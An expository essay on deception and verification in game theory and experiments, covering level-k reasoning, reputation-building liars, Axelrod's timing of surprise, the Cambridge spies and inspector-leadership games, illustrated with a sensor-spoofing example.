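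The experimenters also sorted 17 senders by level of reasoning, taking an honest sender as level 0. One fitted level 0, four fitted level 1 and three fitted level 2. Four others behaved as the equilibrium predicts, four gave the best reply to what receivers actually did, and one fitted none of these patterns.

Eye-tracking provided a check on these labels. A level-1 sender should look at the payoffs for the secret number and for the number they want the receiver to pick, and a level-2 sender should look one step further. For five of the six eye-tracked senders at these levels, the label based on their messages also best fitted where they looked. The evidence for level 1 is weaker than it seems, because the screen did not show the bias, and every sender had to compare the same payoffs as a level-1 sender to work it out.

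Senders looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the secret number as at those for any other number. In rounds with a bias of 2, a statistical model that used both the message and the sender's gaze got the secret number wrong 38% of the time, while receivers got it wrong 78% of the time. Wang, Spezio and Camerer point out that senders who knew about this could fake their gaze by staring at the wrong numbers on purpose.

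Suspicion works better when it takes the liar's motive into account. In *Designing good deception*, Oey, Schachner and Vul had 193 students play a game in which one player draws ten marbles and reports how many are red. More red marbles mean more points for the reporter. The other player can accept the report or challenge it, and loses as many points as the number reported if the challenged report was true. This penalty corresponds to the inspection cost in the sensor example.

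When half the marbles in the box are red, drawing one red marble is as unlikely as drawing nine. A checker who thought only about the odds would challenge both reports. The students, who played against a computer program, challenged more often as the reported number rose, although very low reports were too rare to support firm conclusions. Players in this game gain nothing by reporting fewer red marbles than they drew, so challenging low reports would mostly lead to penalties for false accusations.

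### A signal that is usually false

Top, de Weerd and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, studied players who could have done well by trusting each other. In their Mod-Signal game, two players each choose one of 24 numbers arranged in a circle, and a player scores a point by choosing the number exactly one step ahead of the other's. Before each round, one player signals the number they are supposedly about to play, and the two alternate in this role. If every signal were honest and the other player always chose the number one step ahead of it, someone would score in every round.

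Suppose Ann signals 10. Bob plays 11 if he believes her, so Ann might play 12 instead. If Bob expects that, he plays 13, and Ann might then play 14. Because there are so many numbers, each extra step of reasoning leads to a different choice. This isn't possible in the sensor game, which has only two actions.

The 21 students played what they had signalled in only 26% of rounds against each other and 30% against a computer program. Receivers played one step ahead of the signal in 30% of rounds against each other and 26% against the program. The players scored in about 15% of the rounds in which they could have. Their choices clustered at the distances that Ann and Bob's reasoning predicts, and the clusters shrank with each step. Few players seem to have gone beyond second-order reasoning, which means thinking about what the other player thinks you are thinking.

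Although the signals were false seven times in ten, the signallers' most common choice was still the number they had signalled, followed by the number two steps ahead of it. For a receiver who knew only these overall frequencies, the best choice was therefore to play one step ahead of the signal, but receivers mostly did something else. When there are many ways to lie, knowing that a message is probably false may not help much in guessing the truth.

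However, the students received a flat 10 euros, so their points were worth nothing, and they could see both scores throughout. Eighteen of the 21 described the game in terms of winning, losing or opponents. Top and colleagues also caution that playing a different number is not always a lie, because after a few rounds both players may have stopped expecting the signal to be honest.

People therefore have no fixed tendency to trust too much or too little. Individual receivers in the first two experiments erred more by trusting, while Sutter's receiver teams and the Mod-Signal players erred more by doubting. The last two groups had reason to see the other side as rivals or time to talk themselves into suspicion. That may explain their doubt, but the games differ in too many ways to be sure.

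With quick feedback, people can correct their estimate of how deeply an opponent reasons. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) had 86 participants play versions of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. The opponent's level stayed the same for 40 rounds at a time, and nobody told the participants what it was. About 80% of participants adapted to all three levels. Participants saw the opponent's choice after every round, which makes this much easier than judging an adversary whose successful fakes are never discovered.

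### A receiver too clever for a simple partner

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses computer simulations to show how a receiver equipped to deal with scheming senders can fail against a simpler one. The agents play twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, each keeps its part. If it refuses, both get nothing. All the agents except one have a threshold, the smallest share they are willing to take.

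Mentalizing means reasoning about what someone else believes and wants. The agents' depth of mentalizing runs from −1 to 2, and each is designed to deal with a partner one depth below:

- At depth −1, senders have no model of the receiver. The random sender makes random offers whatever happens. The threshold sender opens by offering nothing, raises its offer after a refusal and tries to give less after an acceptance.
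- At depth 0, the receiver works out which of these two senders it faces, usually from the first offer. It refuses the threshold sender's offers until they improve. From a random sender it accepts anything above its own threshold, because refusing would not change the next offer.
- At depth 1, the sender takes advantage of this by posing as random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would not make, and then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will take.
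- At depth 2, the receiver knows this trick. It refuses low offers so that the sender will take it for a receiver with a high threshold, and a sender that has been holding back then offers more.

The depth-0 receiver doesn't notice when the schemer's offers drop and stay low. It believes the offers are random, and a random sender is as likely to produce a run of identical offers as any other particular sequence. Extra reasoning helps the depth-2 receiver do better against the same schemer.

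Extra reasoning slows the receiver down when the sender really is random. A schemer would also make random-looking offers, so the depth-2 receiver needs five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, while the depth-0 receiver needs two.

The depth-2 receiver loses more against the threshold sender. It assumes that its partner is either a depth-1 schemer or a random sender. The threshold sender's offers are too low for a schemer trying to look random, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. It then accepts most of the offers because it thinks refusing would achieve nothing. But the threshold sender raises its offers only when the receiver refuses. The receiver never refuses, so it never sees the evidence that would prove it wrong.

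In the simulations, a depth-0 receiver needs about six refusals to bring the stingier threshold sender to its limit of 0.5. If the offers then stayed close to that level, the receiver would earn a roughly estimated 3 units over the remaining six rounds. A receiver that accepts offers near zero for all twelve rounds earns next to nothing. This resembles the mistake of the level-4 verifier, which gives in to a simple adversary because it reasons too deeply about a clever one.

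Alon and colleagues conclude that this kind of false suspicion arises only if the partner's behaviour is ambiguous and the receiver takes the ambiguity as intentional. They tested this by making all the strategic agents choose more erratically. The depth-2 receiver still mistook a random sender for one at depth 1, but it took that sender to be clumsy and fairly generous, and treated the odd offers as accidents rather than deception.

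The depth-2 receiver fails because its designers gave it no way to consider that its partner might be a threshold sender, even though it can simulate one inside its model of the schemer's thinking. The simulations therefore don't show that deep reasoning is harmful in itself. Standard level-k models limit reasoners in the same way. Alon and colleagues suggest using a cognitive hierarchy instead, though they did not simulate this. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes using anomaly detection to defend against deception.

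### The suggested link to paranoia

Alon and colleagues propose that paranoia may involve the same process. People with persecutory delusions tend to blame bad events on other people's malice. On this account, they may reason too deeply about people who have no hidden purpose, such as a friend who doesn't wave back because he didn't see them. Psychologists have often looked for the opposite problem, a deficit in the ability to reason about other minds.

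This is a hypothesis, and the simulations included no patients. Alon and colleagues suggest testing it by having people play the ultimatum game against computer partners that reason at different depths. They predict that people with strong paranoid tendencies will do as well as anyone against a partner that is really scheming, but will treat simple partners as if they reasoned more deeply than they do.

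Horita (2023), in *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, recruited 884 Americans for a game in which one player chose between splitting a dollar equally with a receiver and leaving the receiver with only 10 cents. The unfair choice never earned the first player anything extra, and in one version it cost them 10 cents. Receivers who scored higher on paranoid thinking expected more people to make the unfair choice, but they were no more likely to protect themselves by taking a guaranteed 30 cents. These receivers expected malice, but the study did not measure how many steps ahead anyone was thinking, so it does not show that overthinking was the cause.

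### Moscow and its Cambridge agents

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence came to suspect some of the best agents it ever had. Kim Philby, Anthony Blunt, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean and John Cairncross had all studied at Cambridge and worked for the Soviet Union from inside the British state. Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin describe the episode in *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), which is based on notes Mitrokhin made as an archivist for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

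Moscow distrusted the agents partly because they were so successful. They supplied enormous quantities of secret documents, and officers in Moscow found it hard to believe that Britain would let men with communist pasts near such material. Moscow was also suspicious of what the agents did not supply. Philby, who worked for Britain's foreign intelligence service, reported that it was not running a spy network in the Soviet Union. This was broadly true, but Moscow assumed that such a network existed and concluded that Philby must be hiding it.

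In October 1943, Moscow told its London station that the five were British plants. It also sent eight men to follow them and catch them meeting their supposed British controllers. According to Andrew and Mitrokhin, none of the eight spoke English. They found no such meetings because none took place.

Such suspicion was not absurd in wartime London, since Britain was then feeding Germany false reports through German spies it had captured and turned. Moscow's mistake was to treat both abundant secrets and missing ones as signs of deception, reading abundance as an attempt to win its trust and gaps as proof that Britain was holding something back.

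Moscow stayed in contact with the agents and kept collecting their documents. Of the three errors, it mainly made the error of needless inspection. It used a surveillance team, its officers spent time building a case against their own sources, and the strangers trailing the agents around London risked exposing them. Discounting good intelligence may have done more harm, but nobody can reliably measure the effect of decisions that Moscow might have made differently.

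Moscow had suspected the group of passing false information, but by the summer of 1944 it had largely changed its mind, partly because material from other sources matched documents that Philby had supplied. A plant's false documents would have been unlikely to agree with independent sources.

### Evidence that cannot change a belief

Bayes' rule has a form that makes this kind of trap easy to see. To update the odds that a source is a plant, multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence:

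P(evidence given a plant) / P(evidence given an honest source)

A ratio above 1 makes the plant theory more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't change its probability.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% suspicion, which is odds of 1 to 4. An honest source sends good material 80% of the time and poor material 20% of the time. Ten reports arrive, eight good and two poor, which is the average record of an honest source. What the analyst makes of them depends on what they expect from a plant:

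| What the analyst expects from a plant | Ratio for a good report | Ratio for a poor report | Suspicion after ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix as from an honest source | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 90% good reports, 10% poor | 1.125 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Whatever has just arrived, with 90% probability | 1.125 | 4.5 | 93% |

In the second row, the analyst believes that the enemy would take care to supply a plant with good material. Each good report then raises the suspicion a little. But a plant who sends more good reports must send fewer poor ones, so each poor report lowers the suspicion. The evidence can therefore count against the theory, and over ten reports the suspicion falls.

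The analyst in the last row explains every report after seeing it. If the report is good, a plant would want to win trust, and if it is poor, a plant would want to withhold secrets. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, but together they give a plant a 90% chance of sending a good report and a 90% chance of sending a poor one, which adds up to 180% instead of 100%. No consistent theory can treat both kinds of report as signs of deception. An analyst who does will become nearly certain that an honest source is a plant, and more evidence will only strengthen the mistake. Moscow's officers left no such figures, but their treatment of the Cambridge agents comes close to this analyst's reasoning.

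The first row is harder to criticise because it contains no error in logic. A careful plant might copy an honest source's record, so the analyst can't learn anything from the reports themselves. They need evidence that a plant could not copy so easily, such as the independent material that reached Moscow in 1944.

A verifier in the running example can test one suspicion and not another. Suppose it suspects that the adversary is spoofing every attack. Harmless cases don't help test this, because they read "clear" 95% of the time whether or not the suspicion is true. If the verifier inspects an alarm and finds an attack, the adversary did not spoof that attack, so a single such case disproves the suspicion. Finding an attack behind a "clear" reading supports it, because an attack is ten times as likely to read "clear" if the adversary spoofs every attack than if nobody spoofs.

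Suppose the verifier suspects that the adversary leaves the sensor alone only because it expects to be inspected. The verifier cannot test this suspicion while it inspects everything. An adversary that has never thought of spoofing would behave the same way, so every likelihood ratio is 1. If the suspicion is wrong, the verifier loses 0.665 per case for as long as it keeps inspecting everything.

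## Good records built up for a single deception

A long run of accurate reports usually counts in a source's favour, but much less so if an adversary may control the source and be keeping it truthful until a lie would gain the most. Until then, the adversary sends what an honest source would send, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Germany used this tactic against Moscow during the Second World War, after gaining control of the Red Orchestra, the Soviet Union's most important spy network. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) describes how the Germans kept the network's radios transmitting and at first sent accurate and important information. The Germans presumably wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a false message would do serious damage. Moscow had therefore experienced the same trick that it wrongly suspected its Cambridge agents of playing.

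### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an enemy controls a source, and that an honest source always tells the truth. A careless enemy lies half the time, so it has only one chance in 1,024 of sending ten true reports in a row. A patient enemy sends ten true reports with certainty. If the analyst thinks that a quarter of enemies are patient, the record changes the probabilities as follows:

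| The source is | Before any reports | After ten true reports |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 94.1% |
| Controlled by a careless enemy | 15% | 0.02% |
| Controlled by a patient enemy | 5% | 5.9% |

The record lowers the total suspicion from 20% to about 6%, so it is useful evidence. But the chance of a patient enemy rises slightly, because the record rules out careless enemies but not patient ones. Another hundred true reports would leave that chance at 5.9%.

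On an ordinary day the analyst can accept the next report, since a patient enemy would still be telling the truth. On the day when such an enemy would strike, the chance of a lie is 5.9%. At the running example's stakes, checking is worthwhile when that chance is above 5%, so the analyst should check despite the perfect record.

### Friends, enemies and the value of credibility

The patient enemy above was simply assumed to wait. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explains why waiting can be worthwhile. A receiver must decide whether to trust a sender who may be a friend or an enemy, and can judge the sender only by its actions. A sender becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information over time. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while, and Sobel describes when it benefits from using that reputation to deceive the receiver.

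A game with two rounds is enough to show the mechanism. In each round the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the sender reports 0 or 1. The receiver picks any number from 0 to 1, then learns the truth and loses the square of the difference between that number and the truth. An enemy gains whatever the receiver loses, while a friend always tells the truth. The second round counts *k* times as much as the first, and the receiver starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the sender is an enemy.

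The receiver's best choice differs from the report by the probability it assigns to a lie. If the receiver hears "1" and thinks there is a 20% chance of a lie, it picks 0.8.

An enemy that lies in the first round to a fully trusting receiver gains 1. The receiver then knows the sender is an enemy, ignores the second report and picks 0.5, which gives the enemy another *k*/4. If every enemy instead tells the truth in the first round, the receiver's suspicion is still 20% in the second, and a lie then gains the enemy 0.8² × *k*, or 0.64*k*. Waiting is better if 0.64*k* is greater than 1 + 0.25*k*, which means *k* must be above about 2.6.

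When *k* is smaller, some enemies lie at once, in just the proportion that makes lying and waiting equally profitable:

| Weight of the second report | Enemies that lie in the first round | Suspicion after a true first report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 4% |
| 2 | 23% | 16% |
| 3 or more | 0% | 20% |

A true report raises the receiver's trust only to the extent that an enemy would have lied. When the stakes are the same in every round, most enemies lie early rather than wait, so a truthful sender is probably a friend. If a later lie would gain much more, all enemies tell the truth until then, and the receiver learns nothing from the earlier reports.

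In the meantime, even an enemy supplies good information. Sobel's theory therefore gives a reason why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, though the receiver has difficulty knowing when the arrangement will end.

### An experiment with one report that matters more

Ettinger and Jehiel tested a longer version of this game in Paris, with 417 people in 23 sessions. Each sender stayed with the same receiver for 20 periods, and the receiver learned after every period whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

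In the standard sessions, two senders in ten were computer programs that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the truth. Receivers knew about the programs and that human senders lied in half their messages on average. They did not know how human senders were paid. Everyone played five such games with changing partners.

In equilibrium, most human senders lie before the fifth period. If most waited until then, receivers would trust the first four messages and doubt the fifth, so a sender would gain more by lying earlier. Human senders therefore vary which of the first five periods they first lie in. Each true message then raises the probability that the sender is an honest program, from 20% at the start to 33%, 47%, 59% and 65% after four. Yet the receiver should be more careful after the fourth true message, because the chance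 that the next message is a lie falls to 8% in the fourth period but jumps to 35% in the fifth.

In equilibrium, 14% of human senders would tell the truth four times and then lie. In the experiment, 28% did. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier. Receivers who had seen four true messages acted as if the chance of a lie were about 29%, but they were slightly more likely to be facing someone about to lie than an honest program.

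Ettinger and Jehiel looked separately at receivers who had seen no lie before the fifth period. Of these, 57% became steadily more trusting through the fifth period. Another 24% became more trusting up to the fourth period and then turned cautious. Expected earnings over the five periods were 695 points for the cautious group and 615 for the trusting group.

The sessions also varied the conditions:

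| Sessions | Truth four times, then a lie: equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% |
| Only one sender in ten is an honest program | 7.5% | 25% |
| The fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know how senders are paid | 14% | 19% |

The tactic was less common with the bigger prize than in the standard sessions, although in equilibrium it should have been more common. The third row therefore supports the equilibrium less than it appears to. One possible reason for the drop is that the larger weight drew receivers' attention to the fifth period.

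Ettinger and Jehiel prefer a model in which three quarters of players reason coarsely. Coarse receivers know that human senders lie half the time and assume this holds in every period. After four true messages, they conclude that the sender is 80% likely to be honest and see only a 10% chance of a lie in the next message. The other quarter of senders anticipate this and save their first lie for the fifth period. The other quarter of receivers expect that lie but act trustingly for the first four periods to hide this from the sender.

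This model predicts that 27% of human senders will use the tactic, but Ettinger and Jehiel chose the proportion of coarse players to match what they observed. Roughly the same proportion also fits the receivers, 24% of whom turned cautious, and this is better evidence for the model. The instructions may also have encouraged coarse reasoning, since they gave receivers an average rate of lying and didn't mention the senders' motive.

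When receivers did know the motive, the tactic still worked well in the first two games. In the last three it had no significant advantage, so receivers or senders had adjusted. A verifier that faces this kind of deception once, from an adversary who has prepared it for years, is like a player in their first game.

### When to use a hidden advantage

Unlike the players in Paris, who knew from the start which period would matter most, governments usually don't know when a crisis will come. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied how long to hold back a resource that might be exposed when used, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon.

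He illustrated the choice with a dice game in which a player keeps rolling until a number is high enough to accept. On average, accepting any roll wins $7, waiting for a three or higher wins $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3. These amounts fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player wins three times the final number, so the rolls needed to get a six cost more than the six wins.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways into a computer system. In each period, say a year, the attacker sees the current stakes *s* and uses the resource if they reach a threshold *T*. The attacker knows how often different stakes occur but not when. Four quantities determine what the resource is worth:

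- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
- The discount factor, *w*, is the value today of one unit of gain next year.
- *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the attacker does use the resource.

If the attacker uses the resource, it gets *G*(*T*) now and keeps a future worth *wSV*, where *V* is the value of holding the resource. If it waits, it has a future worth *wPV*. Weighting these by how often the stakes reach the threshold and solving for *V* gives

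V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9 and each use halves the chance of survival, so that *S* = *P*/2. If *P* is 1 and the attacker waits for a four or more, it acts in half the years and gains 5 on average each time. The value is 2.5 / (0.1 + 0.225), or 7.69. A threshold of three gives 7.50 and a threshold of five gives 7.33, so four is the best threshold.

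Comparing what the attacker gains and loses by acting now gives the same answer. The attacker gains *s* by using the resource but reduces its expected future value by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. Here that loss is 0.45 × 7.69, or about 3.5, so the attacker should use the resource only on a roll of four or more.

Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes that double at each step, from 1 to 32, because the most important international events matter far more than typical ones. Their formula gives these thresholds:

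| Persistence | Best threshold, stakes 1 to 6 | Years in which the attacker would act | Best threshold, stakes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Years in which the attacker would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | all | 1 | all |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 in 6 | 4 | 4 in 6 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 in 6 | 8 | 3 in 6 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 in 6 | 16 | 2 in 6 |

An attacker with a short-lived resource uses it right away, because it will probably be gone next year. Greater persistence makes waiting safer. Greater stealth favors earlier use, because an attacker that can use a resource repeatedly has little reason to save it. With *P* at 0.8 and stakes from 1 to 6, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

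An attacker waits longest when its resource lasts indefinitely (*P* = 1) but works only once (*S* = 0). With doubling stakes, it should wait for the highest level, 32. On average it acts in the sixth year, and its target sees nothing wrong until then.

A set of deception maxims that the CIA compiled in 1980 gives similar advice. One maxim recommends saving deception assets for a more fruitful use despite the cost of maintaining them, and another recommends leaving until last any step that would give the deception away. The first comes from Axelrod's own work, so its inclusion doesn't independently confirm his model. The maxims draw on historical cases as well as social science, decision analysis and game theory. The historical cases are an uneven sample, because a double agent who was saved for years and then lost without being used is less memorable than one who fooled an army.

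### Reading the model from the verifier's side

Axelrod and Iliev point out that a defender can use the same calculation to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker exploits an unknown weakness. A verifier can make a rough estimate from how long a hidden resource would survive unused, how likely a single use is to expose it, and how unevenly the stakes are spread. When the stakes are below that level, the verifier should expect no deception from either an honest channel or a compromised one.

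This changes how a verifier should weigh a good record. For an adversary with the single-use resource and a threshold of 32, twenty accurate years with stakes of 16 or less have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they provide no evidence about whether the adversary is present. One accurate report in a year with stakes of 32 rules it out. A verifier that averages accuracy over all years gives almost all the weight to years that don't help distinguish this adversary from an honest source.

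Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large. He also suggested that better technology for observing an opponent could increase the potential for deception.

The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that when stakes are high enough, people may think that nothing ought to be trusted. Axelrod replied that something has to be trusted even then. He suggested evening out the stakes where possible. For example, a treaty can divide a military withdrawal into stages of similar importance, so that neither side ever has an especially good moment to break it. Equal stakes also helped in the two-report game above, because most enemies then revealed themselves in the first round.

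A verifier can also lower persistence or stealth, with different effects on the record. Replacing equipment or closing software flaws more often lowers persistence. With doubling stakes and *S* = *P*/2, cutting *P* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the value of the attacker's resource from 32 to 14.3 and its threshold from 16 to 4, so the verifier should expect attacks on less important occasions. Better investigation after an attack lowers stealth. With *P* at 1, cutting *S* from 0.5 to 0 reduces the value from 32 to 21.3 but raises the threshold to 32. This also helps the verifier, though it makes the record look cleaner while a serious attack is still possible.

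### How far to trust the estimate

A verifier rarely has the numbers the formula requires. Axelrod and Iliev give two benchmarks for software. Attacks through previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, and over three years other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers, which suggests that persistence can be close to 1. But the verifier needs the persistence of one particular resource against one particular target, and no comparable statistics exist for double agents.

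Stakes are harder still, because the model treats them as a single number that the attacker knows, while Axelrod notes that they depend on the resource as well as the event. For example, a secret about tank operations is worth little in a crisis fought mainly in the air. The verifier may therefore misjudge which occasion the adversary is waiting for, even if it correctly identifies the one that matters most to itself.

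Gains are no better defined. They include political effects and the extra vigilance that follows discovery, and Axelrod and Iliev say their model most needs a way to estimate gains. They think the attackers who used Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, may have given too little weight to what would happen if the code escaped.

These gaps make the model difficult to test. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to four cases and find that three fit, but they partly infer the inputs from what the attackers did. They conclude that Iran, which attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in apparent haste, presumably saw a strong need to act. They suggest that China, which spied on foreign companies in ordinary times, may have expected its methods to become useless soon, or to still work after being used. Such explanations could make almost any timing look rational.

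The fourth case did not fit the model. In September 2010, China halted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not repeat the threat. China had given up a lasting advantage over a fairly small matter, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it should have waited. A verifier relying on their model would have expected China to wait.

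Even an attacker with perfect information has little reason to follow the best threshold exactly. In the die example with *P* at 0.8, the best threshold is 3, but any threshold from 1 to 4 gives a value within 6% of the maximum. With doubling stakes, the same is true of thresholds from 4 to 16. The formula can support a judgement that a long-lasting, easily exposed resource will probably go unused on minor occasions, but it can't predict on which occasion the attacker will use it.

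It also describes only one side's decision. If the verifier becomes more suspicious whenever the stakes rise, the attacker gains less by waiting for those moments, as in the equilibrium of the Paris game. Axelrod and Iliev leave the interaction between the two sides to future work.

### Using up an advantage a little at a time

A lie that the receiver later checks destroys the sender's credibility at once. Other uses of secret knowledge are harder to detect. A trader with inside information moves the price a little with each purchase, and other traders can't be sure why. GCER, an economics research centre at Georgetown University, calls this the "use it and lose it" property of information.

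Anderson and Smith (2013), in *Dynamic Deception*, model an informed player who uses such an advantage while an opponent watches through noise. In their wartime example, an attacker prepares to invade at one of two places and knows which suits its forces better. The invasion will begin whenever the weather allows, which neither side can predict. The defender sees a running signal *Y* that changes by

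dY = Δ dt + σ dW

where Δ is the difference between the attacker's efforts at the two places, *dW* is random noise and σ is its strength. Preparing at the better place brings an immediate benefit, but it also pushes the signal in that direction and gradually informs the defender.

The defender learns only if it expects the attacker to prepare differently depending on which place is better. If it expects the same preparations in both cases, the likelihood ratio is again 1, now in continuous time, so it attributes every movement of the signal to noise and its belief never changes. But an attacker that always prepared the same way would gain nothing from knowing which place is better, so in equilibrium it reveals some of what it knows.

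How freely the attacker uses its information depends on one number, the discount rate times the variance of the noise, divided by the attacker's maximum effort per unit of time. When this number is large, the attacker uses its information as fully as it would in a game played once, either because the noise hides its actions or because it cares little about the future. When the number is small, the attacker holds back while the defender is unsure. Once the defender is confident enough in the wrong place, the attacker puts all its effort into the right one.

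The attacker can also use resources to increase the noise, for instance by staging diversions. If the number is small, the attacker devotes the most resources to this when the defender considers both places equally likely. The defender gradually learns the truth, but the expected time until it knows for certain is infinite.

A verifier facing such an adversary should look for a slow drift, since there may never be a single obvious lie. Noor and Payró (2026) identify one possible sign in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, which models a predator approaching its prey under the cover of ordinary forest noise. In a safe forest, each sound is independent of the last. When a predator is near, its movements add to the noise, and the longer a streak has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. The prey can therefore learn from the pattern even when each sound by itself is unremarkable.

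A record can also stay clean because nobody can check the statements that matter. *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports an experiment with 579 people, in which project managers saw three cards representing a portfolio and told investors its likely return. Investors could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When managers could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. An investor who counted only detected lies would have mistaken this change for greater honesty.

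## Choosing a checking policy without knowing the adversary's depth

A verifier rarely knows how many steps of reasoning its adversary takes. Laboratory estimates vary from game to game, and the students in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* moved to a higher level with experience, so even a good estimate goes out of date. In the running example, however, the verifier doesn't need to know the adversary's level. At any level, the adversary either spoofs an attack or leaves the sensor alone, and the verifier can calculate the loss from each policy in both cases.

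| Policy for "clear" readings | Cost if nobody spoofs | Cost if the adversary spoofs every attack | Most the verifier can lose by misjudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust them all | 0.335 | 2.045 | 1.045 |
| Inspect two thirds | 0.78 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| Inspect them all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.665 |

The last column compares each policy with the best one for the adversary's actual behavior. A verifier that wants to minimize the worst-case value of this figure should inspect 61% of "clear" readings, which keeps it at or below 0.41 in both cases.

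The 61% inspection rate treats the adversary's behaviour as fixed, so it is less sensible than it looks for a verifier that doesn't know what it is facing. Spoofing benefits the adversary whenever the verifier accepts more than a third of "clear" readings. At 61%, the verifier accepts 39%, so an adversary that learns the rate will spoof every attack, and the verifier's loss will be 1.41. Inspecting at least two-thirds of "clear" readings would remove the reason to spoof.

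### Announcing the rate

Commitment means fixing a policy in advance, in a way the adversary can see, and keeping to it. Economists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader.

Suppose the verifier commits to inspecting slightly more than two thirds of "clear" readings. Spoofing then raises an attack's chance of getting through from about 3% to about 33%. That increase is worth slightly less than 3 to the adversary, and spoofing costs 3, so the adversary stops spoofing. The verifier's cost falls to about 0.78, compared with 1.00 in the mixed equilibrium, where it inspects at almost the same rate.

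This saving comes almost entirely from accepting fewer attacks. Over 1,000 cases, the committed verifier accepts only 3 attacks, compared with 15 in equilibrium, because nobody is faking the readings it lets through. It makes about 712 inspections, compared with 700 in equilibrium. The adversary gains 0.33 per attack either way.

Commitment also makes it useful to raise the cost of spoofing, which achieved nothing in equilibrium. If that cost rises from 3 to 8, the verifier needs to inspect only 11% of "clear" readings to deter spoofing, and its own cost falls from 0.78 to 0.41.

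The main advantage of letting the adversary see the inspection rate is that the verifier doesn't need to know the adversary's depth. An adversary that can see the rate doesn't have to guess how the verifier expects it to reason. It compares what it would gain and lose by spoofing, and a level-1 adversary reaches the same answer as a level-9 one. A level-0 adversary that has never thought of spoofing leaves the sensor alone anyway.

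### An adversary that does not notice

This depends on the adversary seeing the announced inspection rate and believing it. Some adversaries will miss the announcement or assume it is a bluff, and others may spoof out of habit. If the adversary is more than about 39% likely to spoof regardless, the verifier does better to inspect everything.

In the cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, adversaries who knew nothing of the verifier's policy would spoof 78% of attacks. By this rough estimate, about half of all adversaries would have to see and believe the announcement before the committed rate beat inspecting everything. An adversary that attacks only once can't learn the rate from experience, so the verifier has to publish it.

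The verifier also has to know roughly what spoofing costs the adversary. If the true cost is 2 instead of 3, the adversary keeps spoofing until the verifier inspects 78% of "clear" readings. Setting the rate too low is much worse than setting it too high. Inspecting 78% when 67% would have been enough wastes 0.07 per case, while inspecting 67% when 78% was needed loses 0.50. If the cost must be either 2 or 3, the higher rate is better when the chance that it is 2 exceeds 13%.

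### The temptation to stop checking

Once spoofing stops, the inspections start to look wasteful. Only one "clear" reading in 86.5 now hides an attack, so the average loss from accepting one is 0.23, compared with 1 from inspecting it. A verifier that stopped inspecting would reduce its loss by 0.44 per case until the adversary noticed.

When the adversary notices the change, it starts spoofing again, and the verifier loses 1.27 more per case than it did under the committed policy. Departing from the policy therefore benefits the verifier only if the adversary takes almost three times as long to notice the change as the verifier then takes to notice the spoofing. The verifier is likely to be slow, because it has stopped opening the cases that would reveal the fakes, and the drop in alarms looks like an improvement.

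Public transport has the same problem. Avenhaus pointed out that if Munich's ticket inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines. A treasurer who judges inspections by fine revenue will therefore most want to cut them when they are best at deterring fare evasion.

### Leadership in inspection games

Arms control specialists have used this idea for decades. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) call it the inspector-leadership principle in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. The inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance, and under reasonable assumptions the other side then follows the rules.

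Avenhaus's 2004 paper shows how this works when inspections can raise false alarms. If the inspectors only choose whether to verify, the inspected state does not always comply in any equilibrium. Inspectors who were sure of compliance would skip verification to avoid false alarms, giving the state a reason to cheat.

In the leadership version, the inspectors always verify, and they announce how sensitive their procedure will be. Greater sensitivity means a higher false-alarm rate α and a lower miss rate β. Let the state gain d from an undetected violation, lose b from a detected one and lose f from a false alarm. It complies if

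−fα ≥ −b(1 − β) + dβ

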